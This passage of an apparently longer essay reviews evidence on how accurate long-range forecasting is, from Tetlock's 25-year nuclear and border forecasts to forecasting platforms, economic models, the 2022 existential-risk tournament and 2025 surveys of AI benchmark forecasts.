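Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. Forecasters in 1964 expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not say how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. They also predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet reached thousands, millions and billions of users in different decades, so whether the prediction came true on time depends on which of these numbers counts as wide.

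Even precise forecasts can be impossible to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. The commissioned study found two sources for the true figure, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

The forecasters rarely stated probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration even when a grader can determine what happened. Few of the old exercises provide a simple baseline for comparison either. Muehlhauser also doubts that the forecasters had much reason to try hard. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known long-range studies later checked the forecasts.

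Muehlhauser concluded that he could learn little from these exercises. Hardly anyone had tested long-range forecasting properly, so he did not conclude that it fails. He planned to keep making long-range forecasts with probabilities to eventually give the foundation its own record. The closest thing he found to a good test was the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose 25-year forecasts had not yet come due. Tetlock had written in 2015 that there was no evidence that anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from obvious predictions and lucky guesses.

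### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that people made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. The questions were a small addition to a larger project on forecasts of one to five years.

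Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would officially declare itself a nuclear power and confirm this with a test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Fifteen participants counted as specialists on nuclear weapons because they had worked or written on the subject, and nine as specialists on borders and secession. The others were highly educated generalists.

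To give long-range forecasting a fair chance, the researchers chose subjects in which change is slow but occurs in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. They left out countries such as Iceland, which nobody expected to build nuclear weapons. Three of the countries they included became declared nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change, including South Sudan's secession from Sudan and the change to the Russian–Ukrainian border.

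The table gives average Brier scores. "No change" means forecasting 0% every time. "Base rate" means always forecasting the share of events that happened within that period, which nobody could have known beforehand.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | | | |
| No change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
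| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| **Borders** | | | |
| No change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

All of these scores are better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, but so is the score for always saying 0%, which takes no skill. Over five years, the nuclear specialists did no better than a forecast of no change anywhere. Over 25 years, their score was less than half of that forecast's. On borders, both groups beat both baselines at every horizon, so they knew something useful, but the specialists knew no more than the generalists.

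The nuclear specialists' advantage was in discrimination. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the declarations that happened and 9% to those that did not, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. In Murphy's decomposition, the specialists scored 0.046 for discrimination, twice the generalists' 0.023, and the two groups were about equally well calibrated. For border changes over 25 years, specialists gave 37% to those that happened and generalists gave 41%. Both groups gave 14% to those that did not.

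Specialists raised fewer false alarms than generalists. Tetlock and colleagues had expected them to raise many, because specialists have a professional interest in making their subject look dangerous. When nuclear specialists gave a declaration a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy further, most of all for forecasts 25 years ahead.

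The evidence is thinner than the number of forecasts suggests. The main comparison of specialists with generalists uses 126 pairs of scores, and the difference is highly significant if each pair is treated as independent. But the pairs come from only 42 questions, each at three horizons, and the ten that resolved yes all concern India, Pakistan or North Korea. India carried out its tests first, and Pakistan followed within weeks. The evidence that specialists can pick out future nuclear powers therefore comes from little more than two independent episodes.

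Participants also had only about a minute for each country and had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, so anyone who thought the probability was 3% had to write 0%. 65% of the answers were 0%. The rounding hardly affects the Brier scores, but it makes the study a bad test of how well people judge small probabilities.

### Why expertise helped on only one subject

The rushed format may have kept the border specialists from using what they knew. Tetlock and colleagues doubt this, because the nuclear specialists worked under the same conditions and still did well. They think it more likely that the relevant science is better developed for nuclear weapons. Building a bomb requires particular materials and facilities, and engineers understand the steps, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge of what causes borders to change.

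They suggest that answers to four questions might be enough to reproduce the specialists' forecasts. Does the country have an active weapons programme? Does it believe its existence is threatened? Could alliances or treaties reassure it? Could sanctions, military strikes or offers of help persuade it to stop? One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. North Korea tested its first bomb nine years later.

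Tetlock and colleagues compared the groups on hard cases alone to check whether the specialists had been lucky or had gained their advantage on easy cases such as Sweden and Brazil. The specialists stayed ahead when the hard cases were only the three countries that did declare, when the researchers added Iran, and when they then added Iraq, Syria and Libya. The specialists' lead grew slightly when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb.

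In 1997 the participants also gave the probability that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the following ten years, the nuclear specialists gave an average of 5% and the others 13%. No one used such a weapon, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in that decade, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 over the 10- and 25-year forecasts, against 0.73 for the others.

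### How far the result carries over to AI

Some questions about AI resemble the ones about nuclear weapons. Whether a country will train a leading AI model by 2035 depends on its access to chips, electricity and skilled engineers, and on whether its rivals help or obstruct it. A specialist could plausibly rank the candidates better than a generalist. Whether a legislature will pass a particular AI law by then is more like a question about borders, because the causes are political and nobody has a reliable theory of them.

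The arrival of human-level AI is less like either. By 1988 several countries had already built nuclear weapons, so specialists knew which steps to look for. Nobody has yet built human-level AI, and researchers disagree about what it would take. The specialists also showed their skill by ranking about twenty candidates, which did not require precise timing, while the forecaster in the adviser's case has to judge when a single event will happen.

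Her 50% for 2042 is also unlike most forecasts in this study. Of the roughly 2,650 forecasts about nuclear weapons that were clearly above or below 50%, only 149 were above it. The study therefore provides far more evidence about how well people identify countries that will not change than about how reliable probabilities near 50% are.

Speed is another difference, because Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly. They admit that posing easy questions about a calm period favoured the forecasters, and they expect accuracy to fall faster when the rate of change shifts suddenly. The forecasters they tested mostly assumed a roughly constant risk. Under that assumption, someone who gives an event a 20% chance in the first five years should give it 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% over 25 years. The assumption may be reasonable for secessions, but many people who expect human-level AI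 soon think progress will accelerate, and many who expect it late think progress will run into obstacles.

The question about nuclear war may be the closest match to human-level AI, because it concerned one momentous event that had not happened in the previous half-century. The specialists' longest forecasts differed little from the others'. The specialists gave nuclear war a 29% chance within 50 years and 40% within 100, while the others gave 30% and 42%. A reader who trusted the specialists more because of their record would therefore have reached almost the same conclusion.

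Tetlock and colleagues also fitted curves to the scores to estimate how accuracy would decline after 25 years. By these estimates, the nuclear specialists would still beat a constant forecast of 50% after a century, while the border forecasts would stop beating it shortly after 50 years. Both estimates go far beyond the last data point, and a constant 50% is easy to beat when events are rare.

### Accuracy by horizon on public platforms

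Public forecasting websites provide many more forecasts, but over shorter periods. Hobbyists have recorded forecasts on PredictionBook since 2008. In a set of about 47,500 of these forecasts on resolved questions, only 1,369 were made more than five years ahead. Metaculus opened in 2015 and has stricter rules for resolving questions. According to a comment on *exploring metaculus community predictions*, only eight Metaculus questions at the time had a forecast that could be scored from five years before the question resolved.

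PredictionBook forecasts seem to score better at longer horizons. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.162 for forecasts less than a year ahead, 0.162 for one to three years, 0.149 for three to five years and 0.140 for more than five. On Metaculus, the community's combined forecasts did slightly worse at longer horizons, scoring about 0.17 compared with 0.151 at less than a year.

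People probably appear to predict the distant future better than next month because they ask different questions about it. Short-dated questions are often about close contests, such as an election or a court ruling, which attract interest because the result is uncertain. Many long-dated questions ask whether something dramatic will happen, and "probably not" is a safe answer. The following invented example has one question of each kind.

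| Time before resolution | Close election | Dramatic event | Average of available scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | not yet open | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1 year | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 1 month | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

On each question, the forecasts get better as the date approaches. Yet the five-year forecasts have the best average, because only the easy question was open that early. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

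The real data show the same pattern. On PredictionBook, questions that stayed open longer have better scores, while on Metaculus there is no clear relation between how long a question stayed open and its score. Within a single question, later forecasts are generally more accurate than earlier ones on both sites, although for PredictionBook this result appears only after dropping questions with fewer than ten forecasts.

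Neither comparison fully answers the adviser's question. Comparing forecasts across different questions mixes the effects of distance in time and difficulty. Comparing forecasts on the same question avoids that problem, but it shows only that people learn as a date approaches, not how accurate they would be sixteen years ahead on a question nobody has yet asked that early.

The same difficulty affects the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped run from 2011 to 2015. Most of its forecasts looked one to six months ahead. Roughly 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants did about as well as chance, while superforecasters did much better than chance and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with a slow decline in accuracy over longer periods. But only questions that stayed open for more than a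 year had forecasts at 375 days, and those questions may have been unusually easy or hard.

Estimates of how far ahead forecasts become useless depend heavily on the type of curve fitted to the data. For the Metaculus forecasts, one curve nearly reached the score for always saying 50% after about 3.6 years, and another did so after 75 days. For PredictionBook, the same two types of curve gave 18 years and less than one day.

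Calibration by horizon is more informative. On both platforms, events that people forecast more than a year ahead happened less often than the stated probabilities implied. A rough correction fitted to half of the PredictionBook data would lower a 70% forecast to 64% if the horizon was under a year, and to 49% if it was more than five years. The size of the correction is uncertain, because few forecasts that long have resolved and the corrected forecasts were still not well calibrated. Even so, the adviser has some reason to be wary of high probabilities for distant events. He has less reason to apply the same discount to forecasts about human-level AI, which may not share the biases of hobbyists' forecasts about oil prices and elections.

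### Statistical forecasts of the economy

Economists with old enough data can check long-range forecasting methods without waiting for new outcomes. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, used 136 series of about 150 years each. The series cover ten variables, such as growth in income per person, inflation and interest rates, in up to 18 countries. They used six simple statistical models to forecast each series' average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years from its first 48 years of data. They then moved forward one year at a time and repeated the forecasts until the data ran out.

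Each forecast included an interval meant to contain the outcome 68% of the time. The "fixed average" model treats every year as an independent draw around the historical average. The "return to average" model lets a good or bad year affect later ones, with the effect fading over time. The "random walk" model forecasts that a variable will stay at its current value, with no pull back to any average. The table shows how often the intervals contained the outcome. Each cell gives the figure for the median series, with the range for the middle half of the series in brackets.

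| Model | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Growth, inflation and similar** | | | |
| Fixed average | 50% (39–66) | 42% (27–63) | 27% (13–59) |
| Return to average | 70% (61–80) | 66% (53–78) | 54% (28–80) |
| Random walk | 95% (90–97) | 98% (95–99) | 100% (98–100) |
| **Interest rates and similar** | | | |
| Return to average | 55% (45–65) | 40% (27–58) | 31% (24–50) |
| Random walk | 70% (58–77) | 72% (39–84) | 78% (44–89) |

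For growth and similar variables, the return-to-average model was reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years. The fixed-average model was overconfident because bad years tend to cluster, which makes a ten-year average less predictable than the model assumes. The random walk's intervals almost always contained the outcome, but only because they were so wide, typically 14 times as wide as the fixed-average model's at 25 years. For interest rates, which can drift for decades, the random walk worked best. None of the six models was well calibrated at 50 years.

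Lunsford and West also used a proper score that penalizes both wide intervals and misses. By this measure, the return-to-average model did about as well as the fixed-average model on growth and similar variables, so its better calibration did not come with a worse overall score.

This is much better evidence about long horizons than any collection of human forecasts, but it still has few independent outcomes. A country's series contains at most ten separate ten-year periods, four 25-year periods and two 50-year periods. With so few periods, outcomes outside a 95% interval would be too rare to count, so Lunsford and West chose 68% intervals. The countries also went through the same world wars and depressions, so 17 growth series contain less information than 17 unrelated ones would. A forecaster in 1920 also would not have known which model to choose for each variable.

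The adviser can use such models to check claims about AI's economic effects. Someone who predicts that AI will raise average growth in the 2030s far above the model's interval is predicting that a method that has worked fairly well through wars, depressions and earlier new technologies will fail. She may be right, since the model has no information about AI, but she needs a specific reason to expect the 2030s to be different. There is no comparable check for forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, because the models needed 48 years of data before their first forecast and an event that has never happened has no past data to fit.

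### Past predictions about AI

People have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s, but their predictions have most of the faults that Muehlhauser found elsewhere. One 1964 forecast in the commissioned study was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would qualify if it did well on IQ tests and could do nothing else, or if it could beat people at chess. A lenient grader could mark the forecast correct because IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, while a strict grader could mark it wrong because no machine in 2000 could hold an ordinary conversation.

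In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published a collection of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. The predictions most often put its arrival 15 to 25 years after they were made. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and predictions that had already failed resembled those still open. This suggests that expertise had added little, so the adviser has reason to ask how the forecaster arrived at a date sixteen years away.

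Armstrong and Sotala's collection can't show how accurate predictions of human-level AI are in general, because human-level AI had not arrived when they compiled it. Every prediction whose date had passed was wrong, and the rest were unresolved. People who expected AI soon also had more reason to publish a date than those who thought it was centuries away, so the collection probably contains too many early dates. Surveys that put the same question to a defined group, such as the 2016 survey of AI researchers, reduce this bias. Most of the predictions in the collection were also single years without probabilities.

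The inventor Ray Kurzweil described the technology of 2009 and 2019 in detail in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 himself and counted 86% as correct or essentially correct. Volunteers whom Armstrong recruited judged about half of the predictions for 2009 right and half wrong. Volunteers who later assessed the predictions for 2019 judged more than half clearly false.

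The two assessments for 2009 divided the text into separate predictions differently, but most of the gap probably comes from how generously the graders read it. A prediction that people will "commonly" use a device can be true or false depending on whether use by a tenth of the population counts as common. Kurzweil is also an unusual case, because people chose to grade his predictions after he had become famous for them. A fairer test would pick the forecasters before anyone knew the results and give the grading to people with no stake in the answer.

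## Tournaments: AI questions that have already resolved

In a forecasting tournament, the organisers choose the forecasters and fix the grading rules before anyone knows the results. The most useful one for the adviser is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its questions covered AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. Some were due to resolve within three years and others in 2030, 2050 or 2100, so the institute can eventually test whether good short-term forecasters are also good long-term forecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

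### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were either superforecasters, who had top records in earlier tournaments of mostly short-range questions, or experts on the risks in question. Bridget Williams, in an article written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of the institute's other articles reverse the numbers, but hers are almost certainly right. She reports that 89 superforecasters completed the opening survey and 73 the closing one, a loss of 18%. A reader commenting on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cites a similar drop-out rate for superforecasters, 19%, whereas the loss would have been only 9% if 80 had started.

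Participants first forecast alone. The organisers then grouped superforecasters with other superforecasters and experts with other experts, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Next they merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated again and revised their forecasts. Because most of the questions would not resolve for years, the institute paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

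The institute recruited experts by advertising and by approaching university departments, laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), so the experts were not a random sample of their professions. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes such risks unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out before the end.

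The resolved questions had answers in different units, such as dollars per kilogram of hydrogen and percentages on a maths test, so the institute can't simply add up the errors. It instead reports accuracy in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary between people. If the scores follow a bell curve, a lead of 0.18 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and a lead of 1.82 would move someone from the 3rd to the 50th. These scores compare participants with one another, so they don't show how accurate the forecasts were in absolute terms. Someone will be at the 50th percentile even if the whole field badly misjudged AI.

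### AI progress exceeded both groups' forecasts

Four of the resolved questions concerned AI systems' results on tests. Three were about MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

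| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold standard by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Domain experts, meaning experts answering questions in their own field, assigned the actual results two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. But they also underestimated progress on all four questions.

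The Bayes factor from earlier measures how strongly this favours the experts. If we treat each group as one forecaster and the four results as independent yes-or-no events, the four ratios multiply to about 65 to 1. But the results were not independent, because the same general improvement in language models lay behind all of them. At the other extreme, suppose both groups thought the Olympiad result could happen only if the other three did too. The probability of all four would then equal that of the Olympiad result alone, and the factor would fall to 8.6/2.3, or 3.7 to 1. The true factor is somewhere between these figures, and probably much closer to the lower one.

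Earlier evidence supports this. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. At first, both AI experts and superforecasters expected much too little progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters still expected too little progress. However, the second-year comparison used forecasts from the 2022 tournament itself, so it is not independent evidence.

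Other forecasters have not shown the same bias. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, examined a Metaculus tournament on AI progress. For each question, it calculated the percentile of the community's final forecast at which the true value fell, the same measure Arnold and colleagues used to test calibration. Across all questions, the percentiles were spread evenly enough that a statistical test showed no sign of bias. There was also no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead were worse than those less than a year ahead. But pooling different kinds of question can hide errors in opposite directions, so the forecasts could still have been too low on benchmarks and too high elsewhere.

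The experts may have led in the 2022 tournament because they generally expected fast progress, rather than because they knew more about AI. Anyone with that expectation would have scored well on these four questions, and people who work on existential risk are more likely than most to have it. If progress in language models had stalled in 2023, the same expectation would have made the experts score worse than the superforecasters.

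### Why the groups tied overall

Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. A real gap on AI is still possible, because a plain average over 38 questions shrinks a lead on 4 of them to about a tenth of its size.

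On climate technology, both groups instead expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes and the experts' was 600,000.

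The experts were further off than the superforecasters on both climate questions. Experts may tend to expect fast change in their own field, which would explain why they did better on AI and worse on climate technology, although different people counted as experts on the two subjects. If this explanation is right, the experts' AI forecasts deserve extra weight only while AI keeps advancing quickly. In 2028, the adviser could not know whether AI would keep advancing quickly up to 2042.

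Individual participants did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But the participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the recent trend. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events, which did not occur, or slow-moving quantities, whose trends continued.

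These formulas are a fair standard for the whole tournament, but a tie with them is a better result on some questions than on others. The "no change" formula almost certainly did poorly on the AI tests, where scores rose far beyond what either group expected. It would have done very well on a question about whether terrorists would use a biological weapon. A forecaster can therefore tie with the formula overall while being far more accurate on the questions that matter for AI policy.

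The median of all participants' forecasts was more accurate than individuals' forecasts by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the "no change" formula, but they did not beat trend extrapolation. Medians help when some people's forecasts are too high and others' are too low. Suppose the true value is 50. If five people say 20, 35, 55, 70 and 90, they miss by 22 on average, while their median of 55 misses by 5. But if all five are too low, saying 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40, they miss by 27 on average, and their median of 20 misses by 30.

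The forecasts of hydrogen prices and carbon capture were far off even though they were already medians. Combining opinions removes individual mistakes but not shared ones.

### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The adviser would most like to use short-range results to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust. The tournament is one of the few studies that can test this, because the same people answered both kinds of question. The domain experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 20% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. They were about equally accurate on the resolved questions, so their record does not favour either group's long-range estimates.

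The institute also divided individual participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared each group's median estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Accuracy and beliefs about risk could still be related. If the analysis included about 110 people, as the drop-out rates suggest, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.19 to be statistically significant. A true correlation would have to be about 0.26 to have an 80% chance of passing that threshold.

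Luck in the scores makes a relationship between skill and beliefs about risk even harder to find. Suppose a quarter of the variation between participants' scores reflected lasting skill and the rest came from which events happened to occur. A true correlation of 0.4 would then show up as only 0.2. The 38 questions may also contain less information than 38 independent questions would. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* counts 59 questions in the tournament where the institute counts 172, probably because the institute treats each due date as a separate question.

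The main difficulty is that the two camps gave similar answers about the near future, and more participants would not solve it. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports much more agreement about AI's near-term progress than about its risks. The organisers also compared the participants most and least worried about AI and found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-range indicators.

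Suppose people who are worried about AI give a benchmark result a 25% chance and sceptics give it 20%. If the result occurs, it favours the worried camp by only 1.25 to 1. An observer who started evenly divided would need about ten independent results like this to become 90% confident in that camp's near-term forecasts. The observer would still need a reason to think that a camp that forecasts benchmarks better also forecasts extinction better.

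Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that participants who strongly believed in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. Four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, hardly changed anybody's mind. Karger and colleagues suggest that people agree about next year but disagree about 2100 because they look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and do so more freely when no result will soon prove them wrong.

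The same pattern would appear if everyone had reasoned carefully. Someone may expect ordinary progress until 2025 and a disaster in 2060 because she thinks AI systems become dangerous only when they can outwit the people controlling them. Her near-term forecasts would match a sceptic's, but their views of 2100 would differ because of a disagreement that no question due by 2025 could settle.

The questions about disease show a similar split. The median superforecaster gave a 0.012% chance of human extinction from a pathogen by 2100, and the median expert on biological risk gave about 1%, over 80 times as much. Yet Williams reports that the two groups gave fairly similar estimates for specific dangers, such as laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons. She suggests that at least one group may have failed to connect its overall estimate with its estimates of these dangers. Or the experts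 may have been thinking of dangers that the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. Only seven of these experts completed the final survey, so another seven could easily have given a different median.

The next large set of questions resolves in 2030, and the groups' forecasts differ more clearly on some of them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will barely favour the superforecasters.

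### One-year forecasts by people who expected AGI soon

A later survey tested a group with very different views. In late 2024 and early 2025, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

The respondents had chosen to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on social media or in AI Digest's newsletter. Nearly three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. HLMI means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

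The last column of the table shows the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the outcome. RE-Bench scores AI systems on research engineering tasks, where 0 is the score of the starting code and 1 is the score of a human expert's result. The other benchmark scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained it |
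|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
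| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The median forecast was very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on Cybench and OSWorld. Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld outcome as 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%, which increased the median's error from about 6 points to nearly 13. The interval figure for OSWorld may still be based on the earlier outcome.

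Unlike individual participants in the 2022 tournament, the median respondent easily beat a forecast of no change on most of these questions. On Cybench, for example, a no-change forecast would have been off by 47 points, while the median was off by 20. The no-change forecast was more accurate on public concern about technology, because respondents expected a sharp rise that did not happen. On SWE-bench Verified, it was nearly as accurate as the median if it started from the 71.7% that OpenAI's o3 model had already scored.

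The accuracy on FrontierMath was partly a coincidence. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best reported score on the benchmark rose from 2% to about 25%. The median of forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median of later ones was about 10% above it. The median of all the forecasts together was almost equal to the result. The 25% was also OpenAI's own measurement, but the question was resolved using Epoch AI's tests, in which o3's best score was 18.7%.

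Several of the other outcomes depended on details of measurement. The RE-Bench result came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and nobody had run the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which might have scored higher. A July update changed most of the OSWorld tasks halfway through the forecast period. Whether a forecast on such a question was nearly exact or off by a few points is therefore only weak evidence of the forecaster's skill.

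Overall, about 77% of the 80% intervals contained the outcome. This is only weak evidence of good calibration, because the roughly 900 intervals covered just seven outcomes. Everyone who answered the revenue question was forecasting the same outcome, so the 58% in that row shows that this outcome was unexpected, but it is little evidence about whether the same people are generally overconfident.

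### Why revenue surprised the forecasters

The revenue forecast was the survey's largest miss, even though the respondents probably expected faster AI progress than almost any other group. They may have confused the yearly revenue rate at the end of 2025 with total revenue during the year. Epoch AI read the respondents' 33 explanations. Nine clearly referred to the yearly rate, two to total revenue, and 22 were unclear, so confusion was probably not the main cause.

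The starting figure was also out of date, because the survey used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. End-of-year figures would have put the three companies' combined rate at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have raised that to at most $19.2 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, about 4.8 times the corrected starting value. Better data would have reduced the error, but most of it came from respondents expecting much slower growth.

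On Cybench, some respondents ignored the existing trend and reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because they would attract unwelcome attention. Forecasting a benchmark score therefore involves guessing both what companies' models can do and which tests the companies will run and publish.

Four questions concerned OpenAI's own ratings of the dangers of its models. The median forecasts were a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework. Three outcomes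 are too few to show that the respondents lacked skill, but such questions are risky to rely on because a company can change its own categories.

Epoch AI concludes that the respondents were mostly right about benchmarks and had a mixed record on risks and effects in the wider world. It suspects they had less good data to extrapolate from for those effects.

### Whether short timelines went with better forecasts

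The survey allows a more direct test of timeline beliefs than the 2022 tournament, whose organisers had correlated accuracy with estimates of risk. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the five benchmarks, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second group averaged +0.059, where higher is better. The gap is tiny compared with the range of scores on the survey's leaderboard, which run from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

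People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than others did. Actual results were above the median forecast on some benchmarks and below it on others, so neither higher nor lower forecasts were consistently more accurate. Epoch AI also points out that a person can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still have a long timeline. It gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize. They disagree about when AGI will arrive partly because they disagree about how much one can learn from benchmark scores.

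The comparison also included few real sceptics. If half the respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, about four-fifths of the "later" group expected it in the 2030s. The result therefore shows that people expecting HLMI in 2029 and people expecting it in 2035 were about equally good at forecasting benchmarks one year ahead. It provides almost no evidence about how well people who expect HLMI in 2070 forecast. Even if many such people had taken part, five benchmarks that tend to rise together would be a weak test.

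### Forecasts that events have already overtaken

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the panel's forecasts from November and December 2025 of the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test. The median expert forecast 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

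Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on a set of problems from the third quarter of 2025. The institute says the 2026 question will now resolve at 33% or higher, so the median expert's forecast for 2030 came true about five years early. But a quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

The jump is less dramatic in terms of problems solved. According to a reader's comment on the article, the set contained 15 hard problems. When the panel answered, each of the four best models had solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two of which none of those four had solved. The experts' median forecast of 14% meant about two problems, which was about three too low. The problems on the site also change over time, so the same model might score lower on the next set.

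Lists of such results have the same bias as sets of questions that resolve early. A record score can only go up, so a forecast that is too low can be proven wrong within weeks, while one that is too high can't be proven wrong until its deadline. The panel's LiveCodeBench Pro forecast was too low, but a list of such misses would not show that the panel underestimates AI in general.

Questions whose answers can move in either direction avoid this bias, because neither optimists nor pessimists can be proved right before the due date. For example, the panel also forecast how much leading AI companies would be worth per employee in 2026. The latest figure at the time of the forecast was $14.2 million. The median expert gave a 25% chance that it would be $13 million or less and a 25% chance that it would be $21 million or more. Share prices will affect the answer as much as progress in AI.

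## Surveys of AI researchers: accuracy and the effect of wording

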